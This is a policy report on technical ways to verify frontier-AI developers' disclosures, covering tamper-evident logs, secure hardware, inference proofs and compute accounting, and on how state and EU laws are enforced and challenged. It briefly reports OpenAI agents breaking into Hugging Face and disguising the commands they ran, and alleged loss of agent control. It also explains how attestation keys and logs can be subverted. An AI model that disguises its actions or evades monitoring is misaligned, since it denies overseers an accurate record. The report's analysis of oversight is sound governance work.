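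The same method would suit redacted disclosures, because developers must keep the unredacted text for five years. If a company published a fingerprint of the full document alongside the redacted version, an investigator could later check whether the text the company handed over was the original. Separate fingerprints for each section would let the company reveal one section and keep the rest secret. An Illinois auditor who isn't allowed to take copies could keep fingerprints of the documents instead, so that a second auditor could confirm they were seeing the same ones. A fingerprint would reveal whether the company had substituted a different document, but it couldn't restore one the company had deleted.

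### Logs that show tampering

A company's logs are the main evidence of what its agents did, and the company can normally edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Larger systems use a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log.

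Web browsers already rely on such logs to detect fraudulent website certificates, using a system called Certificate Transparency. *Right to History* (2026) describes the system's two main checks. One proves that a particular entry is in the log, and the other proves that a newer version of the log still contains everything in the older one. Earlier research found that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 KB of proof. The technique is well established for certificates but new for the actions of AI agents.

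This kind of logging protects only entries made before an attacker takes over the logging system, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). That is a serious limit when the attacker may be the model. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised the commands they had run, and a log on a system they controlled could have recorded their false entries exactly as written.

The company itself could also tamper with the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that a log run by a cloud provider is of little use when the provider is a party to the dispute. A developer that keeps its own log would have to send the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider about every hour. Otherwise, it could rebuild the entire log without the unfavorable entries.

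A log of this kind could help establish when a reporting deadline began. California requires companies to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A sealed record would show exactly when a monitoring alert reached staff, but not when they understood it.

### Running tests inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can show that a reported score came from the model and questions the company named, which a commitment can't. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data while working on it, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change it. The chip also measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key linked to its manufacturer. Outsiders can check this signed measurement, called an attestation, remotely.

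Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model without either side revealing its secrets. The auditor loads encrypted questions and test code, and the developer loads encrypted weights. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the questions, code and weights. This statement goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one the auditor tested. SecureBio could use such a system to test a model on unpublished virology questions that the developer would never see.

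Their prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in compressed form on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Compression also meant they were testing a weaker model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

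Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models of up to 397 billion parameters on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The protection slowed the models' output by about 1 to 3% with good settings and 30 to 40% with poor ones. It slowed training by 10 to 13%. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

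That is a big assumption, because chip makers design these environments mainly to resist hostile software, and a developer with its own data centre also has physical access to the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an attack called TEE.Fail, in which an attacker taps the connection between processor and memory and exploits a weakness in the encryption. According to *πCreds* (2026), attackers can extract the signing key this way, which "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A company with that key could sign a result for a test it never ran.

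Running the test in a data centre that neither side owns, or using a sealed enclosure that records any attempt to open it, would reduce the danger. Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems generally can't handle the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Proving which model answered

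A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, it can show that the weights behind a published cryptographic commitment produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry partners. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100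 chip.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof covers a 1,024-token request, takes up almost 19 MB and needs about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. Anthropic verified the protocol's security with the Lean proof assistant but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

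The proof also covers less than a customer might expect. By default, it checks only one token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling chatbots normally use to choose words, and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as if it were complete.

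Solberg's own system, Sable, proves how a model generated a whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters, and its proofs generally take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the model. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open models for now.

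Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary chips round in ways that can vary from run to run. In Sable's main test, the converted model's top choice matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. A company would therefore have to serve the converted version to its customers, or honest replies would often fail the check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from unmodified commercial systems, but a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

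Proof methods that need less computation require more trust. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks a small part of the computation in milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. The faster method relies on assumptions about how models differ internally rather than on standard cryptography, and its proofs reveal some of the model's weights.

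A company could also prove only a random sample of its replies, provided it does not learn which ones the checker will choose until it has sent them all. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of its replies, checking 300 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching it. At FlashProve's speed, proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9% to the computing bill.

A proof about the weights alone would let outsiders who retest a model check whether its answers came from the weights described in the release report. It wouldn't show which safeguards surrounded the model, so it might look identical for Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example.

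### Recording how much computing a company used

Outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that legal thresholds therefore depend on what developers report. A developer above the threshold can just say so, but one that claims to be below it has the harder task of proving that it didn't use enough compute to cross it.

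*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this through "compute accounting". Secure chips would issue a signed receipt for every job, and the receipts would have to account for the chips' full capacity. Suppose a company's chips can perform 10^19 useful operations per second, or about 3.15 × 10^26 a year. To prove it didn't train a model with more than 10^26 operations that year, the company would have to show that at least 2.15 × 10^26, about two-thirds of the total, went to other work.

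The sum would be too low if a company rented unlisted chips elsewhere, or deleted a receipt and claimed that the chips were idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats hidden and deleted receipts as a problem that needs its own checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the job took place. These methods are still designs, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists basic questions about how to build them that researchers still have to answer.

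Direct proofs of training exist only on a small scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving training on 512 tokens took 130.6 seconds. At that rate, proving 15 trillion tokens sequentially would take over 100,000 years, so a developer could prove only a sample.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a sampling scheme for full-size models. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training method, then publish fingerprints of its intermediate results during training. An auditor would pick steps for the developer to prove. Because a company could invent consistent records for work it never did, the auditor would also install a device to monitor traffic between the machines. The researchers estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months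 away.

Those estimates are untested, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or the mixture-of-experts models that many developers now build. Reinforcement learning counts towards the state laws' threshold, so a developer could prove that its initial training stayed below it and still be subject to the laws' duties.

### Matching proofs to legal duties

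| Disclosure | Most suitable method | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model passed the computing threshold | Hardware records of computing use | The listed chips had too little unexplained time to train such a model | Chips missing from the list |
| Test results in a release report | Commitment to the plan and weights, then a test in secure hardware | These weights got this score on these questions | Whether the test was any good; other tests |
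| Identity of the deployed model | Zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware | The committed weights produced this reply | Safeguards outside the weights |
| Retention of redacted text | Commitment to the full document | The company has kept the original | Whether the redaction was justified |
| Incident records | Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed an entry after an outsider received the log's fingerprint | Events that never entered the log |

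A state could require cryptographic commitments to redacted documents and test plans almost immediately, because they need no special hardware and reveal nothing. Proofs of a deployed model's identity look like the next most practical option. The AViD account calls them technically tractable and commercially useful, since they also protect a developer against tampering by its own staff. Verified computing totals would help most in determining which models the laws cover, but they are the furthest from use.

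None of these methods can show that a company used sound judgment. A proof can establish that a model scored 0.58 on a virology test, but people still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That decision is difficult for human auditors too. Proofs also can't establish why a company dismissed an employee, or whether a pilot programme for customers was really an evaluation.

Technical proofs are also of limited use for incidents. If an agent acts on a machine that keeps no log, there is no record for a proof to cover. Even a complete and untampered log doesn't help until somebody notices what is in it. Anthropic's first search missed the break-in transcripts, and a cryptographic seal on them would not have led anyone to read them sooner.

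## How are the laws enforced, and could they be overturned?

An audit or a technical proof can expose a violation, but very few officials can penalise a company for one. In the three states, those officials are mainly the attorneys general, who must first win a civil case. In the EU, the European Commission can fine a company directly, and the company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice.

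### Penalties and who can seek them

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office in the Department of Financial Services for ownership statements | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for ownership statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
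| Ways to get evidence | Subpoenas under general state law | Subpoenas under general state law; filings that the office can require by rule | Subpoenas under general state law; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Demands for documents; testing of the model, with access to source code |

Under the California Business and Professions Code's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a company can incur a penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is, so a report that is a day late should cost far less than $1 million.

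SB 53's penalty clause, like New York's, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer must also publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and one of the world's most capable models could therefore conceal a critical safety incident without risking this penalty. California prosecutors might still be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices in general, but that law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

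Even a large developer seems to face no penalty for breaking some of its duties. For example, it must keep the unredacted text of its published documents for five years. But deleting the text early isn't a failure to publish, send or report anything, so none of the four items clearly applies unless the developer promised in its framework to keep the text.

Of the three states, only New York gives a specialist office broad power to add disclosure duties. The New York State Senate text lets the office, which is in the Department of Financial Services, consider new reporting or publication requirements that would make frontier AI safer or more transparent. Its examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and submission of frameworks to the office. Under the first, the office could demand an analysis of an incident's causes, which the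 Act itself doesn't require. A company that failed to send the analysis would probably face the Attorney General's penalty, because the penalty clause covers any document required "under this article". Large developers pay the office's running costs, so it depends less on the state budget than California's emergency office does.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing an ownership statement and paying its share of the costs. The penalty for not filing, or for failing to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. This is the one penalty the New York office can impose itself, after notice and a hearing. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds that the Attorney General could also seek the larger penalty for a missing statement.

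None of the state laws creates a new power to inspect a company's systems. The attorneys general can demand documents under older laws, such as the New York statute on businesses that repeatedly act illegally. In Illinois, the Attorney General will also receive incident reports directly. If a company ignores a subpoena, the state may have to go to court for an order. The European Commission can fine a company up to the same 3% maximum just for giving it incomplete or misleading answers.

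### What the penalties cost a large company

For a company with annualized revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 equals 0.002% of a year's revenue. The $3 million maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois equals 0.006%. The EU's maximum is 3%, which would be $1.5 billion.

The state penalties take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. For a developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

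A company that considers only money will compare what it gains from a violation with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the company with $50 billion in revenue could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early. If the chance that the state detects and proves the violation is 10%, the expected penalty under SB 53 is at most:

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

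Better detection alone wouldn't solve this, because the company would still gain $19 million even if it were certain to be fined. Under the EU maximum of $1.5 billion, the same 10% chance gives an expected fine of $150 million, and even a 1.4% chance would be enough to make the violation unprofitable. But the Commission must keep a fine proportionate to how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a single skipped test would probably be much smaller than the maximum.

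The total penalty depends heavily on the number of violations, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. If the company skipped the same promised test for twelve models, a court could find twelve violations, worth up to $12 million, or one continuing failure, worth up to $1 million. In New York, twelve violations could cost up to $34 million if every one after the first counts as "subsequent". If a violation is subsequent only when it follows an earlier penalty, the maximum is again $12 million. New York's law sets a daily penalty for violations involving ownership statements but not for others, which suggests that the others aren't counted again each day they continue.

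California courts have sometimes counted violations generously under other laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A court would be unlikely to treat each reader of a misleading model card as a separate violation, because with a maximum of $1 million per violation, the total would be far out of proportion.

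Damage to a company's reputation could easily exceed any state penalty. If a proven violation drove away customers worth 0.5% of revenue, the company in the example would lose $250 million. At a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss, including the penalty, would be about $25 million, which is more than it gained by skipping the test. At a 5% chance, it would again come out ahead by skipping the test. The 0.5% figure is invented, and some customers may not care whether a company broke a promise about a biology test. But detection matters more when a violation could cost the company far more than the state penalty.

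Investors could add to those costs by suing. None of the three laws gives them a right to sue over a violation, but federal securities law lets shareholders seek damages when a company misleads them about something important. A state's finding that a company misrepresented its safety work would be useful evidence in such a case. The risk grows when a company sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive. They would still have to show that the misstatement was important to investors, and a missed deadline for updating a framework might not be important to them.

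### How a disclosure law can hide violations

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how low the chance of detection can be. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

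In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures at 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and in practice each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that published nothing might use no such tool, have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or be violating the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

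City officials didn't do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department.

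The frontier laws should avoid part of this problem because they cover so few companies. An official could check in an afternoon whether five developers have published frameworks. The problem is more likely to recur where developers decide for themselves whether a duty applies. If a model card has no risk summary, the model might be below the computing threshold, or the company might be breaking the law. The lists of large developers that New York and Illinois will publish from 2027 will be of limited help because they will include only companies that have filed a statement.

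The Comptroller's findings also suggest that access isn't enough if officials don't know what to look for. Hirst and Hossain write in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. People with those skills could check whether a company's test records support its published claims.

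### Investigations and the suit against OpenAI

By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53. Its Department of Justice had received public allegations, including the Midas Project's February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. In September the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including for loss of control, despite committing to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This accusation should be easier to judge than the first because anyone can check whether the assessments were published, although people may still disagree about what OpenAI had promised.

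The Hugging Face break-in led to much more official activity. On 24 August Alabama, which isn't one of the three states with a frontier disclosure law, announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the attack. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleged a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California served its own investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was reportedly examining OpenAI and other developers too (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*), and the European Commission had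 sent requests for information to leading developers.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

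The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The older laws have advantages for the state because neither depends on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and both let prosecutors ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

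SB 53 could still play a part, because violating another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Both allegations resemble violations of SB 53. But to prove a breach of SB 53, the state would have to show that the broken policy was part of the framework the law requires OpenAI to have.

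The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these events may have been minor, but the company had publicly announced far fewer. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages to outsiders. If that is true, even an attorney general conducting a formal investigation was struggling to get the records needed to check the company's account.

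### Could Congress override the state laws?

Congress can override, or preempt, a state law by passing a federal law that conflicts with it or expressly replaces it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium.

The Trump administration then looked for ways to act without Congress, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It could argue, for example, that a state is regulating business in the rest of the country. New York could partly answer that argument because its Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate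 at least partly in the state.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also asked whether it could preempt state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it, and it would be hard to argue that a communications law covers a company's biology tests.

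Two drafts in Congress during 2026 offered some federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Illinois will require audits once a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

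In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release, so a company could face stricter rules under the draft than it does now.

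Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is a national product and that companies shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different sets of rules. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and nuclear and biological weapons experts that no state can match. Wiley points to New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and calls the RAISE Act "another unique state standard".

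The complaint about a patchwork is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general. Latham & Watkins tells clients in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. Where deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest one in every state. Defenders of state laws also argue that the laws produce evidence Congress can use. Ziosi and co-authors describe California's law as an experiment that could support thoughtful federal policy. A three-year freeze would interrupt that experiment, and if it began in 2027, it would probably cover Illinois's first two audits.

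The effect of a federal law on state laws would depend on its wording. A law that overrode only state rules written for AI development could end the duties to publish frameworks and release reports but leave the Unfair Competition Law in place. California might still be able to continue a case like the one against OpenAI, but it would have fewer published promises to compare with the company's conduct.

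### When a federal rule can replace a state duty

California and New York can let a company report incidents under an equivalent federal system, and Illinois can accept a federal substitute for its Act. Unlike preemption, these arrangements let the state decide whether the federal rule is good enough.

Under New York's provision, the office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a company declares that it will follow the federal standard, the state treats the company as compliant for as long as it does so. If the company then breaks the federal standard, it violates New York law. Federal guidance is normally not binding, so a company's declaration could make a voluntary standard enforceable in New York. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the Act's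 conditions.

This is much narrower than what companies asked for. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) suggested that the state treat developers as compliant with all state requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It argued that this would protect residents while supporting innovation. It would also have avoided duplicate work, since the Code and SB 53 both require a safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports. But companies submit most of the information the Code requires to the EU's AI Office in confidence. If signing the Code had been enough, a company might have had no state duty to publish its framework, and California couldn't have penalised it for breaking one.

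To qualify under Illinois's law, a federal rule must set standards substantially equivalent to the state's own. Latham & Watkins notes that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. That review alone probably wouldn't qualify, but the firm thinks a later federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments could meet Illinois's conditions.

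### Do disclosure laws violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Courts give states the most freedom to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products or services. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts generally uphold such a requirement if it is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest and isn't unduly burdensome. If a state compels a company to express an opinion on a controversial subject, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it often fails to do.

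The most threatening precedent for SB 53 is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, argued that this forced it to take positions on politically charged questions. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that X was likely to win. It reasoned that the reports went beyond commercial facts because companies had to describe their policies in categories the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce those provisions.

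A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53. The state chose and defined the term "catastrophic risk", and experts disagree about how likely such risks are. A company that thinks fears of losing control of AI are misguided must still publish how it assesses that risk. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content. A developer might compare that requirement to a duty to assess whether its model will give users instructions for making a weapon.

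California would have several good answers. Social media companies had to discuss how they treated other people's political speech, whereas a framework describes how a company tests and secures its own product. SB 53 also doesn't make a company call its model dangerous or adopt any particular threshold, and a developer with reasonable grounds for thinking a risk is negligible can say so. The state has an unusually strong interest in preventing mass deaths. It could also point out that the leading developers published similar documents before any law required them. Their doing so shows that the burden is small, but it doesn't settle the constitutional question, because a company may object to being compelled to repeat something it once chose to say.

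The seven basic facts in a release report, such as the release date and supported languages, should easily meet the *Zauderer* standard. Test scores are factual too, although choosing and interpreting the tests requires judgment. Frameworks are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because a company must explain which risks it considers serious and what protection it thinks is adequate. The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend when applied to product claims, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. It might be harder to enforce against a chief executive's essay on the future of AI.

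Companies could also challenge disclosure laws for exposing trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued over a separate California law that requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

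Companies also have practical reasons not to sue. Anthropic praised SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, so either would look inconsistent if it challenged the law now. A less supportive developer or a trade association could still sue. The result might differ between states, because courts in New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits and don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

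A successful challenge probably wouldn't strike down a whole law. New York's Act directs courts to leave the other provisions in force if they strike one down. A judge who found that the framework requirement compels developers to express opinions could therefore block it but leave in place the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is a more ordinary regulatory filing. But the state could then no longer penalise a developer for breaking its framework, since developers wouldn't be required to have one.
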